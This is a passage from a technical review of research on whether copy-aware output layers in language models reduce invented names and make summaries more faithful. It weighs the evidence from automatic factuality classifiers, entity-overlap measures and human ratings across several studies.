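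|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity precision | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | 50% |
| Named-entity error, using a Wikipedia article on the election | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | 25% |
| Proper-noun overlap with the source | Match | Match | No match | No match | F1 of 62% |
| Proper-noun overlap with a reference that names Goldsmith and Johnson | Match | No match | No match | Match | F1 of 67% |
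| Perfect FactCC, by sentence | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | 25% |
| Perfect DAE, rejecting a sentence for one bad arc | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | 25% |

The overlap scores count each word of a name separately and treat "Conservative" as an adjective. Lee and colleagues designed named-entity error for open-ended text, but the same lookup works here.

Only that lookup distinguishes Martin Hale from Boris Johnson, and it does so only because a Wikipedia article on the election would mention Johnson. It still misses the false statement about Khan. Entity precision counts the invented spokesman and the real mayor the same way, and so would a perfect FactCC or DAE, because both measure faithfulness rather than truth. Any of these scores can therefore fall because the text contains more true background or more inventions.

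If the first sentence contained "Zac Goldwin", entity precision would stay at 50%, but the overlap with the source would fall to 46% because "Goldwin" doesn't match "Goldsmith". A count of matching words can therefore be more sensitive to failed copying than a count of matching names.

### How well the classifiers did on other summaries

Later studies tested these classifiers on new human labels. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, collected judgments of 2,250 summaries from CNN/DailyMail and XSum. Crowd workers judged one sentence at a time and named the type of any error. The majority judgment agreed closely with an expert's, so crowd work can be reliable if the task is narrow enough.

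According to these labels, 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries contained an error. This gap makes it easy to overrate a measure tested on the combined data. A useless measure that gave every CNN/DailyMail summary a 1 and every XSum summary a 0 would have a correlation of about 0.5 with a simple right-or-wrong label. Pagnoni and colleagues control for this difference, and *QAFactEval* (2021) reports results for the two collections separately.

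The most common errors in XSum were information from outside the article and wrong names or attributes. In CNN/DailyMail, they were wrong names or attributes and unclear or mistaken references, such as a "he" that points to the wrong person. FactCC's training rules cover swapped names well but information from outside the article poorly.

*SummaC* (2021) compared detectors on six labelled datasets. FactCC did well on its own test set but came close to last on FRANK and on XSumFaith, which uses Maynez and colleagues' labels. DAE's balanced accuracy also fell, from 75.9% on FactCC's test set to 50.8% on XSumFaith. The best detector, one of the study's own, had an average balanced accuracy of 74.4% over the six datasets.

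Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, tested whether FactCC failed on XSum only because its training sentences came from other newspapers. They used FactCC's rules to generate new training examples from XSum, and also trained classifiers on 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries. The table shows balanced accuracy on human-labelled summaries.

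| Classifier | Training examples | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence, like FactCC | Rule-based changes | 72.3% | 50.9% |
| DAE | Rule-based changes | 76.7% | 51.2% |
| DAE | Low-ranked paraphrases | 72.1% | 53.0% |
| Whole sentence, like FactCC | Human-labelled XSum summaries | – | 65.6% |
| DAE | Human-labelled XSum summaries | 55.9% at most | 78.7% |

Using XSum articles made no difference. The classifiers were over 90% accurate on new examples made by the same rules but did little better than chance on real XSum summaries, because the artificial errors are unlike the real ones. Of the errors Goyal and Durrett found in BART's XSum summaries, 60% added something from outside the article, whereas the rules mostly rearrange what is already there.

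The labels may be part of the problem. Cao and colleagues point out that Maynez and colleagues' annotators often marked an entire summary as hallucinated if it missed the point of the article. But DAE reached 78.7% after training on those labels, so they are consistent enough to learn from. The human labels helped only on XSum, though. On CNN/DailyMail, the best classifier trained on them got 55.9%, so a detector needs to be tested on the kind of summary it will check.

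### Can a weak measure still compare two systems?

A classifier that makes many mistakes can still rank two systems correctly if it makes the same mistakes on both. Suppose a share p of a system's summaries is consistent, and the classifier approves a consistent summary with probability a and an inconsistent one with probability b. The system's score is then

score = a × p + b × (1 − p)

If a and b are the same for both systems, the difference between their scores is (a − b) times the real difference in consistency. The factor a − b equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. For FactCC, the factor is 0.45 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.08 on XSum.

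If one system scores two points higher than another, the real difference would be about 4.4 percentage points on CNN/DailyMail, which is believable, but about 24 on XSum, which is hard to believe for a small change to a model. Chang and colleagues report gains of about two points on both collections with their best layer for T5-Small. If the test covers all of XSum's 11,299 test articles, chance is unlikely to explain the XSum gain, because random variation in such a difference is only about 0.6 points. More probably, a and b weren't the same for the two systems.

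A small shift in FactCC's approval rates can raise a system's score more than a real gain in consistency. If FactCC approved 31% of consistent XSum summaries and 23% of inconsistent ones, its balanced accuracy would be 54%. A system with a quarter of its summaries consistent would then score 25%, close to the scores that van der Poel and colleagues obtained on XSum. Raising the consistent share from 25% to 35% would lift the score by only 0.8 points. But if a new layer made the wording closer to the article, and FactCC then approved two percentage points more of both groups, the score would rise by two points without any more faithful summaries.

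There is good reason to expect FactCC's mistakes to change when a system copies more. All of FactCC's consistent training examples are sentences copied from an article or close paraphrases of them, and Kryściński and colleagues found that it misjudges heavily reworded claims. A system that copies more produces sentences that look more like those examples. Part of the resulting higher score is deserved, because a fully copied sentence is usually faithful, but FactCC may also give a faithful summary a lower score for using new words. A copy-aware output layer is likely to change how much a system copies, so the assumption that FactCC makes equal mistakes across systems is least safe when researchers test such a layer, which is when they most need it. Chang and colleagues warn that increasing factuality through more copying may not be ideal, and they did no human evaluation.

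Some comparisons made with automatic measures have agreed with human ratings. Goyal and Durrett trained three versions of BART on XSum: an ordinary one, one whose training ignored the examples that were hardest to predict, and one whose training ignored words that DAE had marked as unsupported. DAE, which was trained on human labels, classified 26%, 29% and 39% of their summaries as free of errors. Seven people then rated summaries of 50 articles and on average called 37%, 39% and 47% of them factual, which put the versions in the same order. But DAE overstated the lead of the version it had helped to train over the ordinary one, at almost 13 points compared with nine in the human ratings.

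When van der Poel and colleagues changed only the decoding method, FactCC's score fell while another classifier's rose. A small gain in FactCC is therefore moderate evidence of better factual consistency on CNN/DailyMail, where the classifier works reasonably well, and almost none on XSum. The gain is more convincing if entity precision and the score from a classifier trained on human labels also improve, and extractiveness stays about the same.

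### Newer tests

Current tests mostly replace FactCC with stronger checkers, often large language models that act as judges. The software company Vectara runs a hallucination leaderboard that uses a specially trained classifier to check models' document summaries for unsupported content. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding has models answer requests about long documents. Several language models judge the answers, because a single judge may rate its own developer's models too highly. The test also rejects answers that don't properly address the request, so a model can't do well by writing almost nothing. FaithBench tests the checkers themselves, using human-labelled summaries by modern language models that were chosen because automatic checkers disagreed about them. Checkers will be less accurate on these hard cases than on ordinary summaries.

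The results of these tests still depend on the checker's mistakes, and false alarms matter more as models improve. Suppose 2% of a model's summaries contain an unsupported claim, and the checker catches 90% of these but also flags 3% of the faithful summaries. The measured hallucination rate is then 4.7%, and more than half of the flagged summaries are faithful. A model with half as many real errors would measure 3.9%, a drop of less than a fifth. If that model also reworded its sources more heavily and the checker flagged 4% of its faithful summaries, its measured rate would be 4.9%, and it would rank below the worse model.

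## Do copy-aware layers reduce invented names in text completion?

Copy-aware layers make GPT-2 reuse more of the names in its prompt, but that doesn't show that it invents fewer. None of the main experiments counted invented names directly.

### Names in Wikipedia continuations

Chang and colleagues gave the smallest GPT-2 several different output layers and continued its training on Wikipedia and OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They took 40,000 passages from a part of Wikipedia kept for testing and used the first 20, 70 or 120 words of each as a prompt. The models wrote 360,000 continuations of 50 words each, sampling each token from the five most probable.

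All the models in the table have the same enlarged input to the output layer, so the differences come from the layer itself. The overlap scores are F1 scores in percent. The last column gives the number of proper nouns a model wrote for every 100 in the real continuations.

| Output layer | Perplexity | All words, overlap with real continuation | Proper nouns, overlap with prompt | Proper nouns, overlap with real continuation | Proper nouns written |
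|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 24.08 | 22.90 | 14.84 | 7.49 | 87.7 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 23.82 | 22.88 | 15.49 | 7.70 | 88.9 |
| Context partition | 23.56 | 23.12 | 17.05 | 7.89 | 91.7 |
| Pointer sentinel | 23.53 | 22.85 | 18.21 | 8.16 | 92.1 |
| CPR | 23.42 | 23.05 | 17.92 | 8.16 | 88.2 |

CPR, the layer that combines context partition, pointer and reranker, raised the overlap of proper nouns with the prompt by 21% and with the real continuation by 9%. Over all words, overlap with the prompt rose by only 5%, and overlap with the real continuation barely changed. Training didn't mark which words were names, so the model learned on its own to copy names more than other words. The context partition, which has no pointer, achieved about 70% of CPR's gain in overlap with the prompt, and the mixture of softmaxes, which doesn't treat context words separately, about a fifth.

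The gain in perplexity is small and may depend on the setting. When Godey and Artzi trained 135-million-parameter models from scratch, CPR had a perplexity of 16.33, against 16.34 for an ordinary softmax. Removing the reranker improved CPR to 16.19, which was still worse than their own Copy-Paste head. They tested a simplified CPR without the enlarged input, so this wasn't an exact replication.

The pointer sentinel copied slightly more names from the prompt than CPR did and matched the real continuation equally well. Chang and colleagues argue that CPR is more accurate because it reached the same overlap while writing fewer proper nouns. They are right, but the margin is tiny. If we treat the average scores as coming from one long text, about 8.7% of CPR's proper nouns match the real continuation, compared with 8.5% for the pointer sentinel and 8.0% for the ordinary softmax.

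The number of names that did not come from the prompt can be estimated in a similar way. The prompts averaged 70 words and the continuations 50, so for every 100 proper nouns in the real continuations there were perhaps 140 in the prompts. On that assumption, the ordinary softmax produced about 71 proper nouns from outside the prompt, the pointer sentinel also about 71, and CPR about 68. The pointer sentinel copied more names but also produced more names overall, so the number from elsewhere was about the same. If the prompts had 100 or 200 proper nouns instead of 140, CPR's figure would still be 3% to 6% below the ordinary softmax's, and the pointer sentinel's would still be within about 1% of it.

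These figures are rough because they count each word of a name separately, and they count a name from the prompt as new if the continuation uses it more often than the prompt did. They also include acceptable names, such as the club in a Wikipedia article about a footballer. But they suggest that a 21% rise in copying comes with a much smaller fall, or none, in names that aren't from the prompt.

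### Two prompts, word by word

Chang and colleagues also published next-word probabilities for a few prompts. One lists plates, keys, scissors, toys and balloons, then ends with "I pick up the". In another, the speaker is choosing between John, Alex, Mary, Kathryn and Jack, and the prompt ends with "decided to first talk to". The table gives each model's five most probable next words, with their probabilities in percent.

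| Output layer | "I pick up the" | "decided to first talk to" |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | keys 10.8, pieces 4.5, key 3.6, phone 2.0, balloons 1.9 | John 10.8, the 10.2, them 9.5, him 4.5, my 3.2 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | keys 8.5, phone 3.5, key 3.1, pieces 2.9, balloons 1.6 | John 9.9, the 9.7, them 8.3, Alex 5.5, Mary 4.0 |
| Pointer sentinel | keys 9.1, plates 7.9, scissors 5.0, balloons 3.4, toys 3.3 | John 13.0, the 10.5, Alex 7.6, them 7.6, Mary 3.7 |
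| CPR | keys 7.7, balloons 5.2, plates 3.6, toys 3.0, pieces 3.0 | the 10.6, John 9.9, my 6.0, Alex 5.7, them 4.4 |

For the first prompt, both copy-aware layers pushed "phone" out of the top five, so a model that samples only from the top five would never write it. With the mixture, the model would write "phone" 18% of the time, twice as often as with the ordinary softmax. The pointer sentinel did best on this prompt because its top five words are exactly the five listed objects.

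The second prompt is a less convincing example of hallucination because no model's top five included a name from outside the list. The copy-aware layers only spread the probability over more of the listed people, and Kathryn and Jack still didn't appear. With CPR, "my" became almost twice as likely, which could lead to "my sister" or somebody else who isn't on the list.

In a third example, more copying would be a mistake. After "I like tennis, baseball, golf, basketball, and", both the ordinary softmax and the pointer sentinel ranked "tennis" first, while CPR's top three words were "football", "volleyball" and "soccer". Handling such lists well lowers overlap with the prompt, so higher overlap isn't always an improvement.

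### Sentences with two right answers

Chang and McCallum's ambiguous sentences are a cleaner test because the next word must be one of two words in the prompt. Chang and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 with different output layers on these sentences. The table lists the perplexity of the ordinary softmax, the context partition and CPR, in that order, all with the enlarged input.

| Relation | Opposite corners | Adjacent corners |
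|---|---|---|
| Capitals of common countries | 3.36 → 2.19 → 2.03 | 2.61 → 2.13 → 2.01 |
| Capitals of the world | 1.94 → 1.62 → 1.54 | 1.90 → 1.63 → 1.55 |
| Cities and states | 2.32 → 1.87 → 1.81 | 2.21 → 1.88 → 1.81 |
| Family | 3.09 → 2.17 → 2.09 | 2.49 → 2.07 → 1.97 |

With the ordinary softmax, pairs like "king" and "woman", from opposite corners of the parallelogram, were harder than adjacent pairs in every group. With CPR the difference almost disappeared, which is good evidence that a separate hidden state for context words removes the interference from words like "queen". CPR also worked for family words, where a mixture of softmaxes had helped little in the earlier study and did worse than the ordinary softmax in this one.

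Wan and colleagues tested their cache on the same kind of sentences and measured how often the model ranked the two correct words as the most probable. For the smallest GPT-2, HISTALIGN raised this rate from 50.0% to 63.5%, while TRIME, the older way of training a cache, lowered it to 46.4%. For GPT-2 Large, HISTALIGN raised the rate from 75.4% to 82.2%.

In one example from the HISTALIGN paper, the speaker's favourite places are Houston and Pennsylvania, and the text breaks off after "I especially love". GPT-2 Large ranked "Pennsylvania" first, followed by "Harris", presumably the start of Harrisburg, and "Pittsburgh". HISTALIGN moved "Houston" up to second place, but "Harris" was still third, so sampling could still produce it.

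These tests favour copying by design. The answer is always in the prompt, and the models trained on many thousands of similar sentences, so a copy-aware layer can do well by learning to always copy. In ordinary text, the model must first determine whether the next word is in the context.

### Stories

Wan and colleagues also had GPT-2 continue stories from WritingPrompts, a collection of fiction from Reddit. The models read the first 50 tokens and wrote up to 256 more. The coherence score is the similarity between the vectors that a separate model produces for the prompt and the continuation.

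| Training method | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| TRIME | 57.6 | 53.1 |
| HISTALIGN | 61.3 | 53.5 |

The improvement is large for the small model and slight for the large one, but the score is only loosely related to invented names. A continuation that stays on topic or repeats the prompt will score well even if it contains a wrong name. The ordinary GPT-2 Large also scores as less coherent than the ordinary GPT-2 Small.

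Human raters then compared HISTALIGN with TRIME on 100 prompts, with three judgments for each. They found HISTALIGN more coherent in 48% of cases and TRIME in 20%, and saw no difference in the rest. They rated HISTALIGN more fluent in 46% of cases and TRIME in 17%. Wan and colleagues left ordinary GPT-2 out of this comparison because TRIME had beaten it on the automatic scores, so the ratings don't show directly that people prefer a cache to no cache. They asked raters to consider consistency with the prompt but not to verify unfamiliar facts. Raters might therefore have marked down a name that clashed with the prompt, but they had no reason to look up a new one.

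Their sample stories contain one clear copying error. The prompt describes an expedition of Minotaurs. GPT-2 Large with ordinary training produced "Minotaurel" and then "Miatarel", whereas the versions trained with TRIME and HISTALIGN both produced "Minotaurs". Easier copying should fix this kind of mistake, which is the same kind as "Goldwin", but this is a single published sample.

In *Towards Coherent and Consistent Use of Entities in Narrative Generation*, Papalampidi, Cao and Kočiský (2022) found a different problem in longer stories, where language models tend to drop the original protagonists after a while and bring in new, irrelevant characters. One story about Daffy Duck switches after several sentences to a mayor called Bill Breen. To measure this, the researchers divide a story into equal sections and count how many sections apart a protagonist's first and last mentions are. For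 a protagonist who first appears in the first of ten sections, the score is 8 if the last mention is in the ninth and 1 if it is in the second.

Papalampidi and colleagues improved coherence, according to both this measure and human judges, by adding a memory of the story's characters that every layer of the network could access, without changing the output layer. Chang and colleagues suggest that their own layers could ease the problem too, but 50-word continuations are too short to show whether a protagonist stays in the story or how often a layer later copies a name that the model invented.

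### The count that would settle it

Chang and colleagues conclude that their layers reduce hallucination because the models copy more proper nouns from the context. The increased overlap with the real continuation supports this better than the copying does, since it suggests that many of the extra copied names were appropriate. But the overlap measure scores a correct name that is missing from the real continuation the same as an invented one, and it credits a matching name even in a false statement.

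A related experiment gives a reason for caution, because better word prediction did not bring the generated names closer to the real ones. *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) examined models that copy next words from a store of over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text rather than from the prompt. The store lowered the perplexity of the smallest GPT-2 from 14.8 to 12.6, a much bigger improvement than any in Chang and colleagues' experiment. But the overlap between the names in its continuations and those in the real ones was 0.13 with the store and 0.14 without it. Three professional editors each compared 45 pairs of continuations and chose the version without the store 51% of the time.

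The study offers two explanations. The store improved the predictions for only 42% of tokens and made the rest slightly worse. It also became less reliable as the generated text grew longer, because the model was searching it with its own writing instead of a human's. The result may not carry over to copy-aware layers, because a prompt is a much smaller and more relevant source to copy from than the store. But it does show that perplexity can improve a lot without the names getting any better.

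A direct test would train two models that differ only in the output layer and give them the same prompts and decoding method. Researchers would list every name in the continuations, set aside those that appear in the prompt, and check the rest against the relevant article and other reliable sources, with people judging the doubtful cases. They would have to compare whole names, so that an invented name such as "Zac Goldwin" doesn't pass. They should report errors both per 100 words and per 100 names, because a model can make fewer errors just by naming fewer people. They would also need to check the names from the prompt separately for swaps, such as Sadiq Khan for Zac Goldsmith.

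Lee and colleagues came closest to testing this with their named-entity error, which is measured by checking names against Wikipedia, but they tested only ordinary output layers. They reduced the error from 33.3% to 14.5% without changing the kind of output layer. To do this, they trained their 530-billion-parameter model further on Wikipedia, with the article's topic added to each sentence, and used a decoding method that adjusts the randomness during generation.

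Godey and Artzi didn't make this count either. Their nearest result is on LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, often a word that appears earlier in it. The Copy-Paste head raised the accuracy of their 1.7-billion-parameter models by 2.5 to 4.0 percentage points, for example from 44.5% to 46.9% with full attention. They don't report whether the wrong answers were other words from the passage or came from outside it. But they have released their models in pairs, one with the head and one without, trained on the same data with the same settings, so other researchers could run Lee and colleagues' test on both.

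## Do copy-aware layers make summaries more faithful?

Copy-aware layers have made summaries somewhat more faithful in several experiments, but the gains are small and few are based on human ratings. In the best result, raters found 26% of XSum summaries faithful when the model had a cache trained with HISTALIGN, compared with 19% for the same model without a cache. Automatic scores mostly rise by two points or less, and it is often unclear how much of the rise comes from rewording the source less.

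### Pointer networks in older summarisers

See and colleagues started from a recurrent summariser that often replaced an uncommon name, date or place with a more common one. When summarising a story about the New Zealand rugby player Francis Saili signing for the Irish side Munster, it called Saili a "dutch international". It couldn't write his surname because "Saili" was not in its 50,000-word vocabulary. For a tennis report, it wrote that Andy Murray had beaten Aljaz Bedene, whom the article mentions only in passing, instead of Dominic Thiem. The pointer-generator got all these names right.

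See and colleagues wrote that there were "no fabrications" in the new summaries, but this was an impression from reading examples, not a count. One of those examples contains a small distortion. The article calls Saili's signing "something of a coup for munster" and then, in the same sentence, reports that head coach Anthony Foley believes Saili will be a great addition. The network stopped copying right after Foley's name, so the summary describes the signing as a coup for both Munster and Foley, even though every name in it is correct.

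The network also seldom wrote anything new, and it copied 35% of its sentences whole from the article. According to Choi and colleagues, about 17% of the words in CNN/DailyMail's human-written summaries don't appear in the article, compared with less than 1% in the summaries from most copying models.

Later studies had people count the errors. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) cites several earlier studies, including one by Tobias Falke and colleagues (2019), for an estimate that around 30% of generated summaries contain unfaithful information. Durmus and colleagues then had crowd workers judge 200 sentences from each of several systems. They left out sentences that a system had copied whole or as one unbroken stretch, since these are very likely to be faithful. The table shows their CNN/DailyMail results. The last column is a rough estimate for all sentences, counting the copied ones as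 faithful and ignoring those that made no sense.

| System | Copying component | Sentences copied whole or as one stretch | Other sentences judged faithful | All sentences (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | Yes | 70% | 70% | 91% |
| FastRL, which selects sentences first | Yes | 49% | 68% | 84% |
| BottomUp, which selects words first | Yes | 26% | 64% | 73% |
| BertSum, which builds on pretrained BERT | No | 14% | 95% | 96% |

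The three systems with a copying component made mistakes at similar rates when they changed the wording. The pointer-generator did better than the other two mostly because it changed the wording less often. BertSum has no copying component, yet it reworded far more and was right far more often, so pretraining seems to have mattered much more than having one.

Copying produced errors of its own. One article reports the death of the world's oldest person, born on March 5, 1898. BottomUp's summary gives that date as the date of death. Another system merged two parts of a football report and named the wrong player as likely to return from injury.

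Maynez and colleagues had people mark the unsupported words in XSum summaries from one system with a pointer-generator and three without. The figures are percentages of summaries.

| System | Intrinsic hallucination | Extrinsic hallucination | Either kind | Faithful or factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator (recurrent) | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 27.3 |
| Convolutional network | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 26.9 |
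| Transformer, not pretrained | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 25.3 |
| Transformer, pretrained as BERT | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 34.7 |

The pointer-generator added outside material (extrinsic hallucination) least often and misused material from the article (intrinsic hallucination) most often, as one would expect of a network that copies text easily but doesn't always represent its meaning correctly. But the pattern is weak. Among the four systems, the only significant difference in extrinsic hallucination was between the pointer-generator and the convolutional network, and no difference in intrinsic hallucination was significant. The systems also differ in much more than copying, so these results can't isolate the pointer's effect.

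Durmus and colleagues got a similar result on XSum. Workers judged 40% of the pointer-generator's sentences faithful, compared with 39% of the convolutional network's and 61% of BertSum's. Although the pointer-generator could copy, about 30% of its words on XSum were absent from the article, slightly more than for BertSum. On CNN/DailyMail, only 0.6% of its words were absent. It copied much less on XSum because the reference summaries it was trained on often add facts.

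If the problem is knowing when to copy, training the gate directly, as Choi and colleagues did, might help. They tested this on basketball reports generated from tables of statistics. With an ordinary pointer-generator, 87.1% of the facts that a program extracted from the reports matched the table. This rose to 93.3% when they trained the gate to copy every word that also appeared in the input, and to 95.4% when they trained it to copy only words missing from the vocabulary. The most accurate version was trained to copy least, though its training still included information about where in the table each word came from. Its choice of facts also matched the human-written reports less well. On news summaries, Choi and colleagues measured word overlap and copying precision but not faithfulness.

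### New output layers on pretrained models

Chang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by fine-tuning the same pretrained model with different output layers. They used two sizes each of T5 and BART and sampled every token from the ten most probable. The table gives FactCC scores in percent for the ordinary softmax, CopyNet, and their own CEPR, which combines partitions and pointers.

| Model | Parameters | CNN/DailyMail: softmax | CopyNet | CEPR | XSum: softmax | CopyNet | CEPR |
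|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 61 million | 46.2 | 48.2 | 48.1 | 25.4 | 27.4 | 27.3 |
| T5-Base | 224 million | 47.8 | 48.4 | 48.7 | 24.9 | 25.3 | 26.0 |
| BART-Base | 140 million | 47.9 | 48.4 | 48.3 | 24.1 | 25.1 | 24.2 |
| BART-Large | 407 million | 49.5 | 48.7 | 50.0 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 24.8 |

CEPR's largest gain was about two points, in T5-Small. In the other models, it gained between 0.4 and 0.9 points on CNN/DailyMail. On XSum, it gained 1.1 points in T5-Base and 0.1 in BART-Base, but lost 1.5 in BART-Large.

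If each score is the share of test summaries that FactCC labels consistent, the standard error of a difference between two systems is about 0.6 or 0.7 points. The T5-Small gains are three times that, and the BART-Large loss is more than twice that, so the loss deserves about as much attention as the gains. Most of the other differences could be chance, even before accounting for variation between training runs.

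The XSum columns are weak evidence because FactCC performs poorly on XSum summaries. Chang and colleagues trained FactCC further on artificial errors made from XSum articles, but a similar, earlier attempt by Goyal and Durrett failed.

Plain CopyNet, a design from 2016, improved T5-Small's FactCC score as much as CEPR did. But on CNN/DailyMail, CEPR raised ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the reference, from 38.3 to 38.8, while CopyNet lowered it to 38.0. Both layers also made the model write more proper nouns. A rough calculation from the average scores suggests that 48% of proper nouns matched the reference with either softmax or CEPR, compared with 46% with CopyNet. By this measure, CEPR seems to have added names without making them less accurate.

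Much of the improvement didn't need a pointer. When Chang and colleagues gave T5-Small only the encoder partition, which scores source words with a separate hidden state, FactCC rose to 47.7% on CNN/DailyMail and 27.2% on XSum. No single layer was best everywhere, though. For BART, the pointer sentinel did slightly better than CEPR on CNN/DailyMail, with FactCC scores of 49.0% in the base model and 50.2% in the large one.

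Results on the other two datasets were mixed. On SAMSum, a collection of chat dialogues with summaries, CEPR changed FactCC by between −0.2 and +0.8 points. SAMSum has only 819 test dialogues, so a difference of two points could easily be chance. The pointer-generator lowered ROUGE-1 by about seven points in both T5 models. Chang and colleagues suspect that its training was unstable because dialogue differs so much from T5's pretraining text.

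The use of names changed most on BookSum, which pairs paragraphs from books with sentences from summaries. For every 100 proper nouns in the references, T5-Small wrote 59 with the ordinary softmax and 73 with CEPR. The F1 score for proper-noun overlap with the reference rose from 14.9% to 18.4%, and FactCC rose from 42.4% to 44.0%. Chang and colleagues suggest that copying matters more in fiction because who "John" is depends on the story, whereas a model has already learned a good deal about Obama.

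More names also means more chances to be wrong. By the same kind of rough calculation, for every 100 proper nouns in the reference, the number that matched the reference rose from about 12 to 16, and the number that didn't rose from about 47 to 57. Many of the unmatched names probably come from the paragraph and are correct, but Chang and colleagues did no human evaluation to check this.

### A cache with human ratings

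Wan and colleagues did use human judges. They fine-tuned BART-Large in three ways: normally, with a cache trained by the older TRIME method, and with a cache trained by HISTALIGN, which teaches the model to rank useful stored states above useless ones. For summarisation, the cache holds the source document's tokens and their hidden states instead of the text written so far. All figures below are percentages. DAE measures errors here, so lower DAE scores are better.

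| Measure | BART | TRIME | HISTALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum: FactCC | 22.2 | 22.9 | 23.1 |
| XSum: entity precision | 72.7 | 74.3 | 75.7 |
| XSum: DAE errors | 68.0 | 66.3 | 63.2 |
| XSum: judged faithful by people | 19.3 | 20.0 | 26.3 |
| XSum: judged informative by people | 63.7 | 66.3 | 65.3 |
| CNN/DailyMail: FactCC | 72.6 | 72.7 | 74.9 |
| CNN/DailyMail: entity precision | 93.5 | 93.4 | 93.8 |
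| CNN/DailyMail: DAE errors | 7.0 | 7.1 | 5.7 |

For each of 100 XSum articles, three workers who had passed a qualification test judged the summaries. They saw the sentences most relevant to the summaries rather than the whole article. They rated ordinary BART's summaries faithful in 58 of 300 judgments and HISTALIGN's in 79 of 300, a statistically significant difference. The differences in informativeness were not significant, so HISTALIGN doesn't seem to have become more faithful by leaving out substance.

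This is the most convincing result for a copy-aware method in summarisation, because the human ratings agree with three automatic measures. But the study was small and covered only one model, and about three quarters of the judgments went against HISTALIGN's summaries too. TRIME also gives the model a cache, but people rated its summaries almost the same as BART's. The benefit therefore depended on HISTALIGN's extra training loss. That loss changes the hidden states throughout the model, so the experiment doesn't show what a cache would do by itself.

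A summary of an article about the world economy shows HISTALIGN at its best. A senior official at the International Monetary Fund had said, "We are clearly at a delicate juncture." Ordinary BART misquoted this as "critical juncture", and TRIME as "dangerous situation". Only HISTALIGN quoted the official correctly.

Even with the cache, a model can copy names correctly and still get the facts about those people wrong. In one boxing report, one of Derry Mathews's opponents had pulled out through illness and another, Ismael Barroso, because he couldn't get a visa. The BART and TRIME summaries were correct, but HISTALIGN generated a sentence in which both men had pulled out "due to illness and illness". Both names in that sentence come from the article, so its entity precision would be perfect.

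HISTALIGN also lowered ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with the reference, by about one point on XSum. Wan and colleagues explain that the references contain unsupported facts, so a more faithful summary should match them less. This is plausible for XSum, but ROUGE-L also fell by 0.7 points on CNN/DailyMail, where the references are much cleaner.

Wan and colleagues' FactCC scores on CNN/DailyMail can't be compared with those of Chang and colleagues, because ordinary BART-Large scores 72.6% in one paper and 49.5% in the other. Neither paper explains the gap. Chang and colleagues let the model read up to 1,024 tokens of each article, while Wan and colleagues let it read up to 512. The two groups also used different batch sizes and training lengths. Chang and colleagues sampled from the ten most probable tokens, which produces more unlikely words than a more cautious decoding method would.

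The way of counting may matter even more, because a score of 72.6% by sentence could correspond to only about 38% by three-sentence summary. The two XSum scores are closer, at 22.2% and 26.3%, but they came from different versions of the classifier, because Chang and colleagues had trained FactCC further on XSum. Since two scores for the same ordinary model differ by 23 points, only comparisons within a paper are meaningful.

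### Copying a whole name at once

The layers so far copy one token at a time, so a model can begin a name correctly and finish it wrongly, as in "Zac Goldwin". *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* describes a mechanism that copies a complete name in one step. A separate program first finds all the names in the source. SpanCopy then represents each one by the average of its tokens' hidden states and compares it with the current state of the decoder. With g for the gate, the probabilities are

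p = softmax([(1 − g) × vocabulary logits, g × name logits])

The softmax covers every token in the vocabulary and every name in the source. If SpanCopy selects "Zac Goldsmith", it writes both words, so it can't follow "Zac" with "Goldwin". But it can still generate a wrong name from the vocabulary. The gate multiplies logits rather than probabilities, so copying is still possible when the gate is fully closed, because each name then has a logit of zero, whose exponential is one.

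The study added SpanCopy to PEGASUS, a pretrained summarisation model from Google, and tested it on news and scientific papers. It ran the experiment once with the full datasets and once with only the examples where every name in the reference summary also appears in the source. The table shows entity precision in percent.

| Dataset | Full data: PEGASUS → SpanCopy | Clean references only: PEGASUS → SpanCopy |
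|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 89.9 → 91.9 | 92.9 → 94.6 |
| XSum | 41.2 → 41.9 | 77.3 → 84.3 |
| Medical papers | 67.0 → 68.9 | 73.6 → 73.7 |
| Scientific preprints | 52.7 → 56.9 | 68.1 → 72.1 |

On XSum, SpanCopy reduced the share of unsupported names from 22.7% to 15.7% when the references were clean. With the full data, the share barely moved, from 58.8% to 58.1%, so easier copying didn't undo what the model had learned from the noisy references. Cleaning the data seems to have reduced unsupported names far more than SpanCopy did, although the clean test set is also easier.

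The references for the scientific preprints contain about as many unsupported names as those in XSum, yet SpanCopy gained four points on the preprints with the full data, so noisy references aren't the whole explanation. The study doesn't explain the difference between the two datasets.

These percentages are much lower than Wan and colleagues' 72.7% for BART on XSum, probably because the two studies count differently. By SpanCopy's count, only 39.9% of the names in XSum's reference summaries appear in the article, compared with 79.0% by Nan and colleagues' count.

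SpanCopy can prevent errors like the one PEGASUS made when summarizing an article about Americans stranded in Yemen. PEGASUS's summary named the CNN correspondent Ivan Watson, who doesn't appear in the source. According to the study, the name may have come from other articles about Yemen in PEGASUS's training data. SpanCopy's summary named only the Americans, Yemen and the US.

On CNN/DailyMail, SpanCopy had higher precision but left out more of the names a human writer had considered important. The share of the reference's names that appeared in the summary fell from 46.9% to 43.2%.

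An extended version of SpanCopy also estimates how likely each name is to belong in the summary. It gained another point on XSum but did slightly worse than ordinary PEGASUS on medical papers. In one summary, it described a statue of a marine crossing the Falklands "during the Falklands War Memorial". The memorial is in the source but isn't an event, so copying a complete name doesn't ensure that it makes sense in the sentence.

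### Are the summaries just copying more?

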